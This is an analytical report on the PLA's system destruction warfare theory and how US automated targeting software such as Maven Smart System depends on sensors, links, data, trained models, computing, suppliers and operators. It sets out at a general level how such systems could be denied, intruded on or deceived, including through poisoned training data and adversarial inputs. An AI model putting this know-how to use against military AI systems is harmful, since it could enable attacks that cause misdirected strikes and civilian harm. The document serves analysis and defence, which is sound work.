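# System destruction warfare and the vulnerability of automated targeting software

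## How targeting software works and what it depends on

Targeting is how an armed force finds something to attack, decides whether to attack it, attacks it and checks the result. Software now helps with every step. It gathers pictures and reports from sensors, marks and ranks possible targets, proposes a weapon, and sends the order to the unit that will fire. The term *targeting software* covers all such programs, from the ballistic computer that calculates how to aim a gun to the AI-enabled platform a headquarters uses to run a campaign.

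Automated targeting software depends on many other things working, most of them outside the computer. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have a theory of war based on attacking such connections. In what they call *system destruction warfare*, a side wins by disrupting, paralysing or destroying the functioning of the enemy's *operational system*, the linked command, firepower, information, reconnaissance and support systems that the enemy uses to fight. Where such an attack could hit depends on what the software does and what it needs to work.

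### Two targeting cycles

American doctrine treats targeting as a cycle of steps that a staff repeats for as long as the fighting lasts. The US Army's cycle has four steps: decide, detect, deliver, and assess. The commander and staff first decide in advance which enemy assets matter most and what should happen to them. Sensors then look for those assets, a weapon or other means delivers the effect, and the staff assesses the result, which shapes the next round of decisions. The joint cycle, which the services share, has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Here, *fix* means to establish where the target is, and *target* means to choose what to do about it and with which weapon.

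The main difference between the two is that the Army's cycle starts with a choice the staff makes before any particular target has appeared, while the joint cycle starts when a target appears. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer, notes in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that most efforts to automate targeting follow the joint model, while the Army's brigades and divisions still use the four-step one. He finds a use for AI in each of the four steps: modeling likely enemy courses of action for "decide", recognizing objects for "detect", matching weapons to targets for "deliver", and interpreting images for "assess". He also wants doctrine to specify when a person must step in.

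The planning of air strikes shows how slow the cycle becomes when people carry the data by hand. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a tasking process that takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. Even when everything works, three or four days pass before aircraft strike. A few aircraft stand by for unforeseen targets, but they are too few to handle changes to dozens of targets. Much of the coordination behind the target list has been done in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, which different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. So the old method, at least for air power, already used computers, but relied on people to connect the information.

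### Three kinds of system

A *fire-control computer* calculates only how to aim a weapon at a target in a given location. It applies known physics to the positions of the gun and the target, the weather and the ammunition. The Army and the Marine Corps run their artillery through a larger, related system, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which also tracks the firing units and carries their orders.

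An *AI-enabled decision support system* gathers and combines data and offers information or options to people, who then decide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support to the 1970s, when systems relied on complex decision trees that experts built by hand. With machine learning, developers train systems on data instead of writing the rules, and a system can now pick out vehicles in live video, sift intercepted messages or draft a briefing.

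Some weapons select targets themselves. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems could already do this in the 1980s, engaging incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators had switched on that mode. Wood and colleagues divide newer weapons of this kind into those that use AI only for the last stretch of flight or after losing contact with an operator, those that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and coordinated swarms.

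Wood and colleagues mainly argue that a criticism of one type of military AI often does not apply to another. The same is true of vulnerabilities. Jamming a data link can cripple a decision support system whose servers are far from the front, but a weapon with its own terminal guidance is designed to keep working when the link drops. A decoy can mislead either of these systems, but it cannot directly mislead a fire-control computer, which does not sense the target and uses the coordinates it is given without checking them. In practice, though, forces now connect these systems, and the best-known example is American.

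### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner and left in 2018 after employee protests. The software company Palantir took over and built a full command-and-control platform. The platform draws on more than 150 data sources, based on Palantir's demonstrations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters, first tried the system in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to how the corps handled targets.

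Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI-enabled decision support system by six functions:

- Ingest: it takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, weather, logistics data, orders and even social media feeds, connects them, and keeps the resulting knowledge base up to date in near real time.
- Generate: it produces information suited to each user's job. An air defender gets a list of threatening aircraft and the units able to intercept them; a logistics planner gets the units most likely to run short of ammunition.
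- Enable: users build their own displays, reports and workflows, and can rebuild them when the situation changes.
- Automate: it carries out routine steps that follow a decision, such as writing a target assignment in the right format and sending it.
- Share: it gives other authorised users all or part of the knowledge base, filtered by classification and by how much bandwidth they have.
- Interface: it exchanges data directly with other military systems, so that nobody has to type the same coordinates twice.

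The interface function connects decision support to fire control. The Army's Maven can draw information about artillery units from AFATDS and, once a person has approved, send back target assignments and fire orders. This removes a slow step and a common source of typing errors, but it also removes a point at which someone read the numbers.

The brief describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which a richer knowledge base supports better tools, the tools make the data easier to use, and users then ask for more sources. This improves capability, but every added source must also keep working and stay accurate.

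Use of Maven has grown quickly, though the counts are imprecise. The May 2024 contract was to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that oversaw Maven, said it had 20,000 active users. By early 2026 every combatant command held licences. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September that use had risen from about 50,000 people in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It is unclear whether "active users" and "people using Maven" mean the same thing. Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, which is hard to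 reconcile with Whitworth's later count.

Since 1 October 2026, every Marine Corps command has been able to give its authorised personnel Maven accounts, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marines have also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven*, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data analysis systems across the department. Using fewer systems reduces duplication and the gaps between them, but it also leaves fewer alternatives if Maven goes down.

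The arrangement is becoming permanent, at least on paper. In a letter of 9 March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a *program of record*, an established programme with its own long-term funding, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. According to the Reuters account of the letter, which ran as Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), the Army would handle future contracts and oversight would pass to the Pentagon's AI office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that this office has since become the Super Intelligence Office and still supports Maven. The designation has probably taken formal effect. Prior (2026) states that it has in *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ: PLTR) Maven Smart System Status*, but the article is written for investors and cites no official or document.

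The largest test so far is Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Officials say that forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and Stanley credits it with helping to strike 13,000 in 38 days. These claims come from people who run or champion the programme, and strike counts don't measure how many of the targets were the right ones or how many the forces would have found without Maven. Stanley's figures average about 340 targets a day, while Whitworth has said that Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If both are right, the software could propose targets far faster than the force could strike them, and something else limited the pace of strikes, perhaps aircraft, munitions or the time people needed to check targets.

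The most quoted claim for Maven is that 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET traces it to an earlier report by Probasco, *Building the Tech Coalition* (August 2024). The claim compares staff sizes nineteen years apart, and nobody timed staffs with and without the software on the same targets. Sensors, networks and weapons also changed in those years, so the software cannot account for the whole difference. The 2003 staff was also fighting a real invasion, with an enemy and a political leadership making demands on it. The figure counts only warfighters, not the software engineers who worked alongside the corps's operators. It is useful for showing the direction and rough size of the change, but it doesn't measure what the software alone contributes. Even if the true effect is a tenth of the one claimed, a headquarters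 that has cut its staff to suit the software cannot go back to the old method on the day the software fails, because it no longer has enough people.

Like Maven, Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel combine data, software and AI to draw intelligence from many sources and support military decisions, though they differ from Maven in many respects. The US Army is building a newer system, Next Generation Command and Control, which puts much of a division's data on one shared platform.

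### One target, from detection to assessment

Suppose a truck-mounted rocket launcher stands under trees, thirty kilometres behind the front. The systems used to target it are of the kind that Maven connects. The Army has already completed its "decide" step, in which the staff put rocket launchers near the top of its target list some days earlier. The remaining steps follow the joint cycle.

*Find.* The launcher fires. A counter-battery radar detects the rockets in flight and calculates their launch point, and a drone films the wood. The video travels over a data link to a server, where a recognition model draws a box around the launcher. In Palantir's demonstrations of Maven, yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. This step alone needs two sensors, a data link, a server, and a model trained on enough images of launchers. Maven's models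 were trained on millions of labelled images. Crifasi warns that advanced neural networks need large labelled datasets, which are often missing at the tactical level. A model may therefore miss a new type of launcher, or an old one under unfamiliar netting.

In the *fix* step, the software turns a box on a screen into coordinates, using the drone's position, the camera's angle and a model of the terrain. The drone usually gets its position from satellite navigation. The software also needs accurate times, because a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in ten seconds. If the radar's and drone's clocks differ by that much, the software may show two launchers, or a single launcher where there is none.

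To track the truck after it leaves the wood and joins other trucks on a road, the system must recognise each new sighting as the same vehicle, perhaps while one drone runs low on fuel and another takes over. A gap in coverage or in the data link is enough to lose it. If a launcher is hidden behind a building for five minutes, the system treats it as an unknown truck when it reappears.

*Target.* Someone has to decide whether to strike and with what. For this step, the software depends on its own side's data about which batteries are in range, what ammunition they hold, where friendly troops are, and what is on the no-strike list. Maven includes a tool that proposes a weapon and munition for each target, but its proposals can be no better than these records. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the Army's logistics reports, which list the ammunition a unit has on hand, have a reputation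 for being incomplete and inaccurate. They found that access to data was a bigger obstacle to such systems than writing the software. The tool may therefore recommend a battery that ran out of rockets an hour ago, and the map may omit a clinic that opened last week.

An operator reviews the proposal and approves or rejects it. Palantir says its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. The value of this review depends on how much time and independent information the operator has, and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when it conflicts with other evidence or one's own judgement.

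In the engage step, once an order is approved, the system passes it to the artillery's fire-control software, which calculates the firing data for the chosen battery. The software needs the battery's exact position and current weather, and the order can reach the crew only over a working link. A guided rocket may itself steer by satellite navigation. That dependence is a design choice. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles, which predated GPS, navigated by comparing stored terrain maps with the ground below.

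*Assess.* A drone or satellite observes the target again, and analysts, sometimes with the help of a model, judge what happened. In Army usage, a target is "destroyed" only if it cannot perform its main function for the rest of the mission, so smoke over a burnt cab is not enough evidence. The judgement then goes back into the knowledge base. If it is wrong, then in the next round either a working launcher drops off the target list or a second battery wastes its rockets on a wreck.

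All six steps depend on computing and suppliers. Mazol called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges. The department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, so it wants secure government-owned centres, computing capacity in the main theatres, and containerised computers near the front. Harper reports that Congress was still considering the programme's funding in September 2026.

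The government owns Maven but contractors operate it, and Palantir builds on other companies' products. In March 2026 Maven was using Claude, a language model from Anthropic, when the Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the model's safety restrictions, as Newsmax noted. No enemy was involved in that dispute or in Google's departure eight years earlier. Allies that buy Maven depend on these suppliers indirectly. Poland has signed a five-year contract for Maven worth about $300 million, and its defence minister stressed that the keys, servers and information would stay with the Polish military, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. That secures the data, but Poland still relies on an American company for the software.

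| Dependency | What it supplies | Steps that need it most | What its failure would mean for the launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Radar tracks, video, satellite images, intercepted signals | Find, track, assess | Nobody sees it, or nobody can tell whether the strike worked |
| Data links | Passage of sensor data, orders and reports | All six | The video never reaches the server, or the order never reaches the battery |
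| Position and time signals | Coordinates and a common clock | Fix, track, engage | Sightings do not match, or the rocket goes to the wrong place |
| Data | Friendly positions, ammunition stocks, no-strike lists, intelligence | Target, assess | The software proposes an empty battery or overlooks a clinic |
| Trained models | Recognition of objects, matching of weapons to targets, summaries of text | Find, track, target, assess | The truck gets no box, or the wrong label |
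| Computing | Processing and storage, in data centres or near the front | Find, fix, track, target | Video piles up unexamined while the truck drives away |
| Suppliers | Software, updates, licences, engineers, outside AI models | None directly; all of them over weeks and months | Faults stay unrepaired, or a component disappears from the system |
| Operators | Judgement, approval, correction | Target, assess | No strike goes ahead, or a mistaken one does |

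An enemy can try to stop the strike on the launcher, or redirect it to another target, in three broad ways. *Denial* makes a sensor, link, navigation signal or computer unavailable. *Intrusion* gives the enemy unauthorised access to the software, its data or the channel that delivers its updates. *Deception* leaves the software running but causes it to detect or learn something false.

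## What system destruction warfare is and what it aims to break

PLA writers start with the parts of an enemy's force that keep the rest of it working, rather than with denial, intrusion and deception. They then ask which missile, jammer or piece of code can reach those parts. Much of what English-speaking readers know about this comes from *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for US Pacific Command. Engstrom read PLA newspapers, journals, officers' textbooks and China's defence white papers, and found the vocabulary of systems almost everywhere.

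### The theory and its vocabulary

The PLA describes modern war as *systems confrontation* (体系对抗, *tixi duikang*), a fight between two operational systems in which the quality of the whole matters more than that of any single ship, aircraft or division. Its theory of victory is *system destruction warfare* (体系破击战, *tixi poji zhan*), which requires a side to paralyse the enemy's operational system while keeping its own running. According to a 2010 Chinese textbook quoted by Engstrom, an enemy in this condition "loses the will and ability to resist". The means can be physical, such as a missile, or non-physical, such as jamming, a network attack or propaganda.

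Chinese has two words that both translate as "system". A *xitong* (系统) is a single system with a specific job, such as a radar network. A *tixi* (体系) is a larger whole that joins several *xitong* and does many jobs, roughly what American engineers call a system of systems. The same thing can be either, depending on the observer. In Engstrom's example, a personal computer is a *tixi* to someone thinking about its hard drive, motherboard and monitor, and a *xitong* to someone thinking about the office network. Maven Smart System is likewise a *tixi* to the engineers who join its data sources and a *xitong* to a theatre commander who also has ships and aircraft to think about. PLA authors use the terms inconsistently, and the PLA's dictionary of military terms uses both for the reconnaissance system. The theory's name contains *tixi*, though, and that affects what the PLA would choose to attack,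 because destroying one radar is worth a missile only if the larger whole then works worse.

The PLA reached this view by watching American wars. In 1991 and 1999, US-led coalitions beat Iraq and Yugoslavia without first wiping out their armies. Yugoslav units came out of the Kosovo war relatively intact but could by then do little as a force. *Multi-Domain Operations in System-Centric Warfare* (Kim, 2026) dates the first lesson to the early 1990s, when PLA strategists concluded that the American advantage lay less in superior aircraft or precision weapons than in the links between command, satellites and firepower. China's 1993 strategic guidelines already reflected this lesson. *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (Wuthnow, 2026), a briefing for an American military course, lists a move from a war of annihilation to a campaign against key points among the changes in those guidelines.

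PLA textbooks often express the idea as arithmetic. In a well-linked force, 1 + 1 > 2, because a radar and a missile battery that share data can do more than either could alone. If an attacker badly damages a subsystem, 1 + 1 < 2, because the surviving parts were built to rely on it. The textbooks also argue that a force now needs control of information before it can control anything else, just as it needed control of the air before it could control land or sea in the twentieth century.

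Iraq and Yugoslavia are weak evidence that paralysing an opponent's system generally wins wars. The coalitions were far stronger than their opponents and might well have won in other ways, and historians still disagree about why Belgrade gave in after 78 days of bombing. Neither war shows how to paralyse an opponent of equal strength that expects the attempt. PLA authors have considered what to do when China's own system is inferior, but they advise little more than gathering superior numbers and concentrating the best units and weapons in the main force.

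### Five component systems

Most PLA sources divide an operational system into five parts. Others merge two parts to get four or split one to get seven, but the functions are the same. The scheme describes the PLA's own forces, but the US Army has applied it to American forces to work out what the PLA would attack. Freese's *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training*, a June 2025 article for units that play the enemy in exercises, sorts likely American targets under the same five headings.

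| Component system | Main parts in PLA writing (Engstrom) | Examples of enemy targets (Freese) |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Command staffs, command posts, the information system that serves them | Theatre command centres, corps command posts, joint task force headquarters |
| Firepower strike | Air, space, missile, naval and land forces that deliver fire | Corps artillery, theatre ballistic missiles, airfields, satellite navigation |
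| Information confrontation | Attack and defence in electronic, network and psychological warfare | Satellite communications, early warning radars, tactical networks |
| Reconnaissance intelligence | Sensors in space, in the air, on land and at sea; network reconnaissance | Satellite ground stations, theatre intelligence units, uncrewed systems |
| Support | Operational, logistics, equipment and information support | Ports, supply routes, corps support areas |

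Neither column has an entry for targeting software, which fits in at least three rows because it draws on reconnaissance, serves command and needs support. The closest match is the part of the support system that PLA writers call information support. It consists of a transmission network, servers with software for image processing, data fusion and AI, a satellite navigation and timing service, and network security. Maven needs nearly the same things. PLA planners have been trying to build something like Maven, so they do not have to obtain it to know roughly what it depends on.

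The PLA assembles an operational system only for a particular campaign, although some components, such as reconnaissance, exist in peacetime. For a blockade of Taiwan, Engstrom would expect at least four such systems to operate at once: one each for the blockade, air defence, firepower and information operations. American targeting software is used daily in peace as well as war, which gives its users practice but also gives an opponent years to study the network or get into it.

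### Four kinds of target

Before choosing targets, a PLA planner is supposed to work out how much each part affects the whole system and where the bottlenecks are. Engstrom found four kinds of target in the literature, which he lists in rough order of importance, though he notes that the PLA is still debating the subject. His sources mostly predate today's AI-enabled platforms, so applying these categories to targeting software is an inference from the theory.

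The flow of information comes first, because every other part needs it. PLA textbooks name data links and important network sites as targets, especially the links that feed headquarters. A unit without them becomes "information isolated", meaning it is undamaged but useless to the rest of the force. For example, an air force radar might send its tracks to the army's artillery software through a gateway, a computer that translates between the two services' networks. If an attack disables the gateway, the radar still tracks and the launchers still have rockets, but the artillery software receives no targets. Kim lists gateways between the American services among the weak points the PLA aims to attack, along with satellite uplinks and data centres.

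PLA authors also want to disable an operational system's *essential elements* (some translators write "essential factors"), which are capabilities such as command and control, reconnaissance, firepower, manoeuvre and protection. The literature has few details on how to do this, perhaps because every enemy differs or because the subject is secret. One textbook mentions elements that "fail or make mistakes", and with targeting software a mistake can do more harm than a failure. Suppose an image-recognition model labels rocket launchers as fuel trucks because they carry netting that was not in its training images. The links and servers all work and the map looks normal, but the force can no longer find launchers. Data, trained models and the judgement of the operators who rely on them are all exposed to this kind of attack.

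The *operational architecture* consists of the nodes and networks that physically house the same capabilities. For targeting software, the obvious node is the computing hardware. A containerised data centre near the front might run recognition, tracking and weapon matching for three divisions, and one missile could deprive all three of these functions. Engstrom points out that attacking an architecture normally takes many successful precision strikes across a wide battlefield. The kind of consolidation Maven has brought can reduce that number, especially if the servers are close together. Keeping working copies at several sites raises it again.

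Finally, the literature calls for attacks on *time sequence* and *tempo*. In PLA terms, an operational system repeats a process of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation, which closely matches the American targeting cycle. An attacker can break the sequence by destroying a weapon just before it receives its order. Staff must then notice the loss, find another weapon and start again. If that takes twelve minutes, a target launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour will have moved ten kilometres. Software that pairs weapons with targets in seconds can help the defender by shortening the delay, provided someone has entered the loss. Breaking the enemy's tempo is a vaguer aim. The textbooks suggest surprise, for instance by pulling back so that an assaulting force has nothing to engage.

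Suppliers do not fit well into any of the four categories. PLA writing on system destruction deals with campaigns in a theatre of war, so a software company in its home country is at the edge of its scope. The closest match is equipment maintenance, which is part of the support system.

Freese, drawing on other Chinese texts, writes that the PLA would attack the component systems in order, starting with command, then advanced weapons, then support, and finally the enemy's morale. This order is closer to Engstrom's list than it may seem, because the data links that PLA authors value most are those that serve command. In both accounts, the systems most exposed to attack are those that connect a headquarters to everything it controls, and these include targeting software. Freese adds that the PLA prefers to attack nodes that are both vital and weak, and that jamming and network attack may be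 the main effort, with missiles in support. A defender who has hardened a command post may therefore still lose the unprotected relay that serves it.

### Changes since 2018

The theory has changed less than the names and organisations around it. In 2021 the PLA introduced *multi-domain precision warfare*, a concept for using networks, data and AI to find the weak points in an enemy's operational system and strike them precisely. The Pentagon described it to Congress in November 2022. American officials saw it as a response to the Pentagon's similar project for linking sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, according to C4ISRNET's *China developing own version of JADC2 to counter US* (2023). Kim treats the concept as the way to carry out system destruction warfare at scale. The Pentagon appears to see the relationship similarly. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick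 and McFaul, 2026) cites the Pentagon's judgement that system destruction warfare is probably China's "principal theory guiding its way of war", with multi-domain precision warfare as the "core operational concept".

Wuthnow's briefing, updated in June 2026, also uses the term "multi-domain integrated joint ops" for combining conventional precision strike with big data and AI to assess and attack an enemy's operational system. Wuthnow calls this only a "related idea" that the PLA is developing, and other slides still use "multi-domain precision warfare", the term it seems to replace. NIDS (2022), a report from the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, had already listed the newer term among the concepts under study in the PLA. The formal doctrine was also provisional. The joint operations guidelines that China's high command announced in November 2020, the subject of CNA's *The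 PLA's New Joint Doctrine*, carry the word "trial" in their title. Outsiders who track labels may therefore mistake a renamed or extended idea for a change of doctrine.

The PLA's organisation has changed more clearly. In 2015 China created the Strategic Support Force, which brought space, cyber and electronic warfare together. Engstrom took this as direct recognition that the PLA had to compete in those areas. In 2024 Beijing dissolved it and, as Bresnick (2024) notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, replaced it with an Information Support Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Aerospace Force. Kim reads the Information Support Force as a sign that the PLA now puts information dominance at the centre. Its name also matches the information support system in the textbooks, which keeps one's own networks running. The theory requires this as much as breaking the enemy's networks. However, the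 split complicates combined strikes, because if the Aerospace Force attacks satellites and the Cyberspace Force attacks networks, a higher headquarters has to coordinate them.

American assessments have become firmer. Engstrom wrote in 2018 that many of the systems he described were still aspirations. Wuthnow now judges that the PLA is in a stronger position to pursue system destruction warfare, with the ideas, organisation and technology already in place. The means he lists are anti-ship ballistic missiles such as the DF-21D and DF-26, land-attack cruise missiles, anti-satellite weapons, jammers and offensive cyber units. He also notes that in a conventional war many of the PLA's means of projecting power would weaken considerably with distance from the Chinese mainland.

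### What Chinese authors write about military AI

If operational systems now run on AI, system destruction warfare should include attacks on the enemy's AI. Chinese authors know how such attacks would work. Bresnick collected 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and studied 59 that discuss obstacles to its use. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. The authors warn that an adversary could contaminate training data, tamper with algorithms or take over control systems. They mention *adversarial samples*, inputs designed to make a machine learning model err. Some observe that the more data a military holds, the harder the data is to protect and the more openings there are for tampering.

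In Bresnick's account, however, the Chinese writers are worried about these dangers to military AI in general and to China's in particular, and they do not set out a plan for exploiting them in American systems. One article cites a 2011 cyberattack on American drone operations at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to show that even the most advanced militaries are open to intrusion, then discusses the difficulty of defence. Bresnick was looking for obstacles, so his selection leans towards complaints, and a real plan of attack would be unlikely to appear in a public journal. The articles show that the knowledge exists in China, but they do not show an intention to use it.

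Procurement documents say a little more about intentions. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Among other things the PLA asked for:

- tools to detect satellite communication signals and interfere with them;
- a library of algorithms for disrupting communications;
- a platform for simulating *social engineering*, the manipulation of people into giving up sensitive information or access;
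- a deepfake system with a library of samples in at least ten languages.

These requests concern what surrounds an opponent's AI: its links, its users, and the public images and text it may take in. Probasco and colleagues discuss the deepfakes as propaganda tools, but since Maven's inputs can include social media feeds, a convincing fake could also enter a targeting database as a false report. None of the requests they describe involves tampering with an opponent's recognition models. Writing about AI in war generally rather than Chinese plans, Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that corrupted data and false sensor readings can be effective without destroying anything, because commanders stop trusting what they see.

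Chinese authors are surprisingly gloomy about their own side's AI. Most of those in Bresnick's study think the United States is ahead, and a group at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military intelligence technology was "still in its infancy". Much of the worry is about data. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complain that the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training, and exercises lack the scale and intensity of battle. Even data from a real battle would be hard to label reliably, because the enemy would be trying to deceive whoever collected it.

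Other complaints concern later stages of the chain. Data links lack the capacity for drone video, and jamming can cut them. Chinese sensors are worse than the best foreign ones, and decoys and camouflage can fool them. Different parts of the force build equipment without common standards, so it is hard to combine into the single operational system that the theory requires. No test programme could cover every situation an autonomous weapon might face. Several authors doubt that commanders should trust recommendations that no one can explain, and some fear that faulty AI could kill civilians, hit friendly troops or start a war by mistake.

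Bresnick acknowledges that this evidence has limits. Some authors have no access to secret programmes. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he counted recommendations as evidence of shortcomings, which is sensible but may make the problems look worse than the authors intended. The articles also stop at the end of 2022. By 2026 Probasco and colleagues rated China as competitive with the United States in large language models, so "infancy" no longer fairly describes the models, though a shortage of combat data is harder to overcome.

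Some of the later requests for proposals appear meant to fix the PLA's own weaknesses. The PLA asked for software to merge radar, satellite, sonar and drone data, networks that can reorganise themselves, and tools to detect intrusions and hidden backdoors. Most of its targeting requests were for finding, fixing and tracking targets, with only a few for assessing damage. Budgets were small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished equipment. The documents do not show which projects worked or whether any unit adopted them, but they do show that the PLA is moving towards the same dependence on software that its theory treats as an enemy's weakness.

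### American and Russian relatives

John Warden, an American air force colonel who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, also proposed beating an enemy by attacking the workings of its system. He described the enemy as five rings, with leadership at the centre, followed by essentials (such as energy), infrastructure, the population and the armed forces. Simultaneous air attacks on the inner rings were meant to cause *strategic paralysis*. Both theories have five parts, but Warden's rings make up a state, while the PLA's component systems make up a fighting force. Warden aimed at the leaders' power to run a country. The PLA texts that Engstrom describes focus mainly on attacking the links and functions that let a force fight a campaign, and they cover building one's own system as much as breaking the enemy's.

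*Network-centric warfare*, which the American navy's Arthur Cebrowski and the Pentagon analyst John Garstka popularised in 1998, is a theory of how to strengthen one's own forces. They argued that forces that share information understand the situation better and act faster. The PLA adopted much of this theory for its own operational system, and its formula "1 + 1 > 2" expresses the same idea. System destruction warfare adds that if networks give a force its strength, an opponent should attack them.

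Current American doctrine also aims to break up an adversary's systems. Kim describes the Army's concept of multi-domain operations as penetrating an adversary's defences, disintegrating its operational systems and exploiting the gaps. Freese finds that the PLA's principles closely parallel the four *defeat mechanisms* in US Army doctrine: destroy, disintegrate, isolate and displace. The main difference is that the PLA treats system destruction as its theory of how wars are won, while for an American commander it is one tool among several.

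Russian military writers have long discussed the *disorganisation* of enemy command, an idea that goes back to Soviet plans for combining jamming with strikes on headquarters and communications. In its classic form, disorganisation supports a larger battle, in which artillery and ground forces defeat enemy troops while their commanders cannot see or give orders. In Engstrom's account of the Chinese theory, the failure of the system can itself decide the war, so the attacker does not need to destroy the army. Freese's version is closer to the Russian one, because the attacker isolates units from their support in order to surround and annihilate them. The two versions require targeting software to be disabled for different lengths of time. Paralysis must last until the enemy gives up if it has to win the war alone, but a few hours might be enough to cover an attack.

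### How far the theory is a guide to what China would do

The American sources agree partly because they share a source. Freese and Wuthnow both cite Engstrom, Wuthnow's slides reproduce his five systems and four targets, and Bresnick relies on RAND studies for the idea of competing systems. Engstrom could use only what the PLA publishes, much of it teaching material, and he warned that important advances might be secret. The main independent support comes from what China has built and organised. It tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007, put space, cyber and electronic warfare under one force in 2015, and invested heavily in missiles that can reach command posts and airfields. These steps are consistent with the theory but don't confirm it, because a country worried about American intervention might have done much of this under any doctrine.

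Owning the means of attack also doesn't give the PLA the connected system needed to direct them. In 2018 the PLA did not regard itself as fully mechanised, let alone networked. It lacked early warning satellites, and Engstrom could not tell whether it had the network or the command skill to manage so many parts. Wuthnow is more confident today, but the requests for proposals suggest that the PLA was still trying out ways to merge its sensor data in 2024. Jamming a frequency or hitting a fixed satellite ground station takes little integration. But finding the bottleneck in a moving enemy force, striking it at the right moment, checking the effect and striking again would require the connected system that the PLA's own experts doubt.

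The PLA's command culture makes attacks on time sequence even harder, because they need quick decisions by people who understand missiles, satellites and networks together. Wuthnow describes a high command that micromanages from the centre, units that must decide by consensus under party committees, and soldiers who spend 20 to 25 per cent of their time on political indoctrination. Officers also tend to stay in one specialism. Only 56 per cent of the senior officers of 2021 whose careers he tracks had held a joint post in the previous decade. These problems affect an opening strike less, because a staff can plan it for months and a committee can approve it in advance. The PLA may therefore be better at an opening strike than at the attacks that follow. Wuthnow's briefing deserves less than full weight here because it teaches American service members, closes with a list of their advantages,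 and uses career figures that are five years old.

According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees AI-enabled decision support as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. If that works, Chinese commanders will decide faster, but they will also depend on the software. An opponent who disables it will then face officers with less practice in deciding for themselves.

China has not fought a war since the theory took shape, so it is uncertain whether it would follow the theory in one. Its leaders might hold back from attacking American satellites or data centres for fear of escalation, which many of the writers Bresnick cites stress as a danger. They might also hope that the threat of such attacks, together with a growing nuclear force, would keep the United States out. Or they might attack as the textbooks recommend and achieve less than they expected. On the first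 day of its 2022 invasion, Russia disabled a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used, but Ukrainian command did not collapse.

The doctrine is therefore a better guide to which parts of an American force the PLA would attack first than to whether it would attack or how successful it would be. The sources are fairly consistent that the first target would be the flow of information, especially the links that connect a headquarters with its sensors and weapons.

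## Cutting off sensors, links, navigation signals and computing

Denial takes away something the targeting software needs but leaves the software intact. If a jammer cuts the link between a drone and a headquarters, the recognition model on the server still works, but no video reaches it. The headquarters map still shows the last positions it received, so operators may not notice at once that it is out of date. The attacker doesn't have to find a flaw in the code or know which model the enemy uses, because radio links, satellite signals and the large buildings that house computers are much easier to reach than the software itself.

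In *China C4ISR and Counter-Intervention*, his testimony to a congressional commission, Dahm (2024) expects the PLA to open a war against the United States with overwhelming missile and electronic attacks of this kind. Chinese doctrine holds that no single measure will paralyse an operational system, so the attacks must be coordinated across the whole system.

### A chain of six steps

If each of the six steps in the joint targeting cycle succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a strike that needs all six will succeed about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). It will therefore fail about one time in four even without an enemy attack.

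If jamming cuts the success rate of tracking to 50 per cent while the other five steps stay at 95 per cent, the whole chain succeeds about 39 per cent of the time (0.95⁵ × 0.5). A second way to track the target, which also works half the time and fails for unrelated reasons, would raise the success rate of tracking to 75 per cent, because both methods would fail together only a quarter of the time. The whole chain would then succeed about 58 per cent of the time.

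| State of the chain | Chance that the strike succeeds |
|---|---|
| All six steps at 95% | 74% |
| One step at 50% | 39% |
| The same step with a second, independent 50% route | 58% |
| The same two routes, sharing one fate half of the time | 48% |
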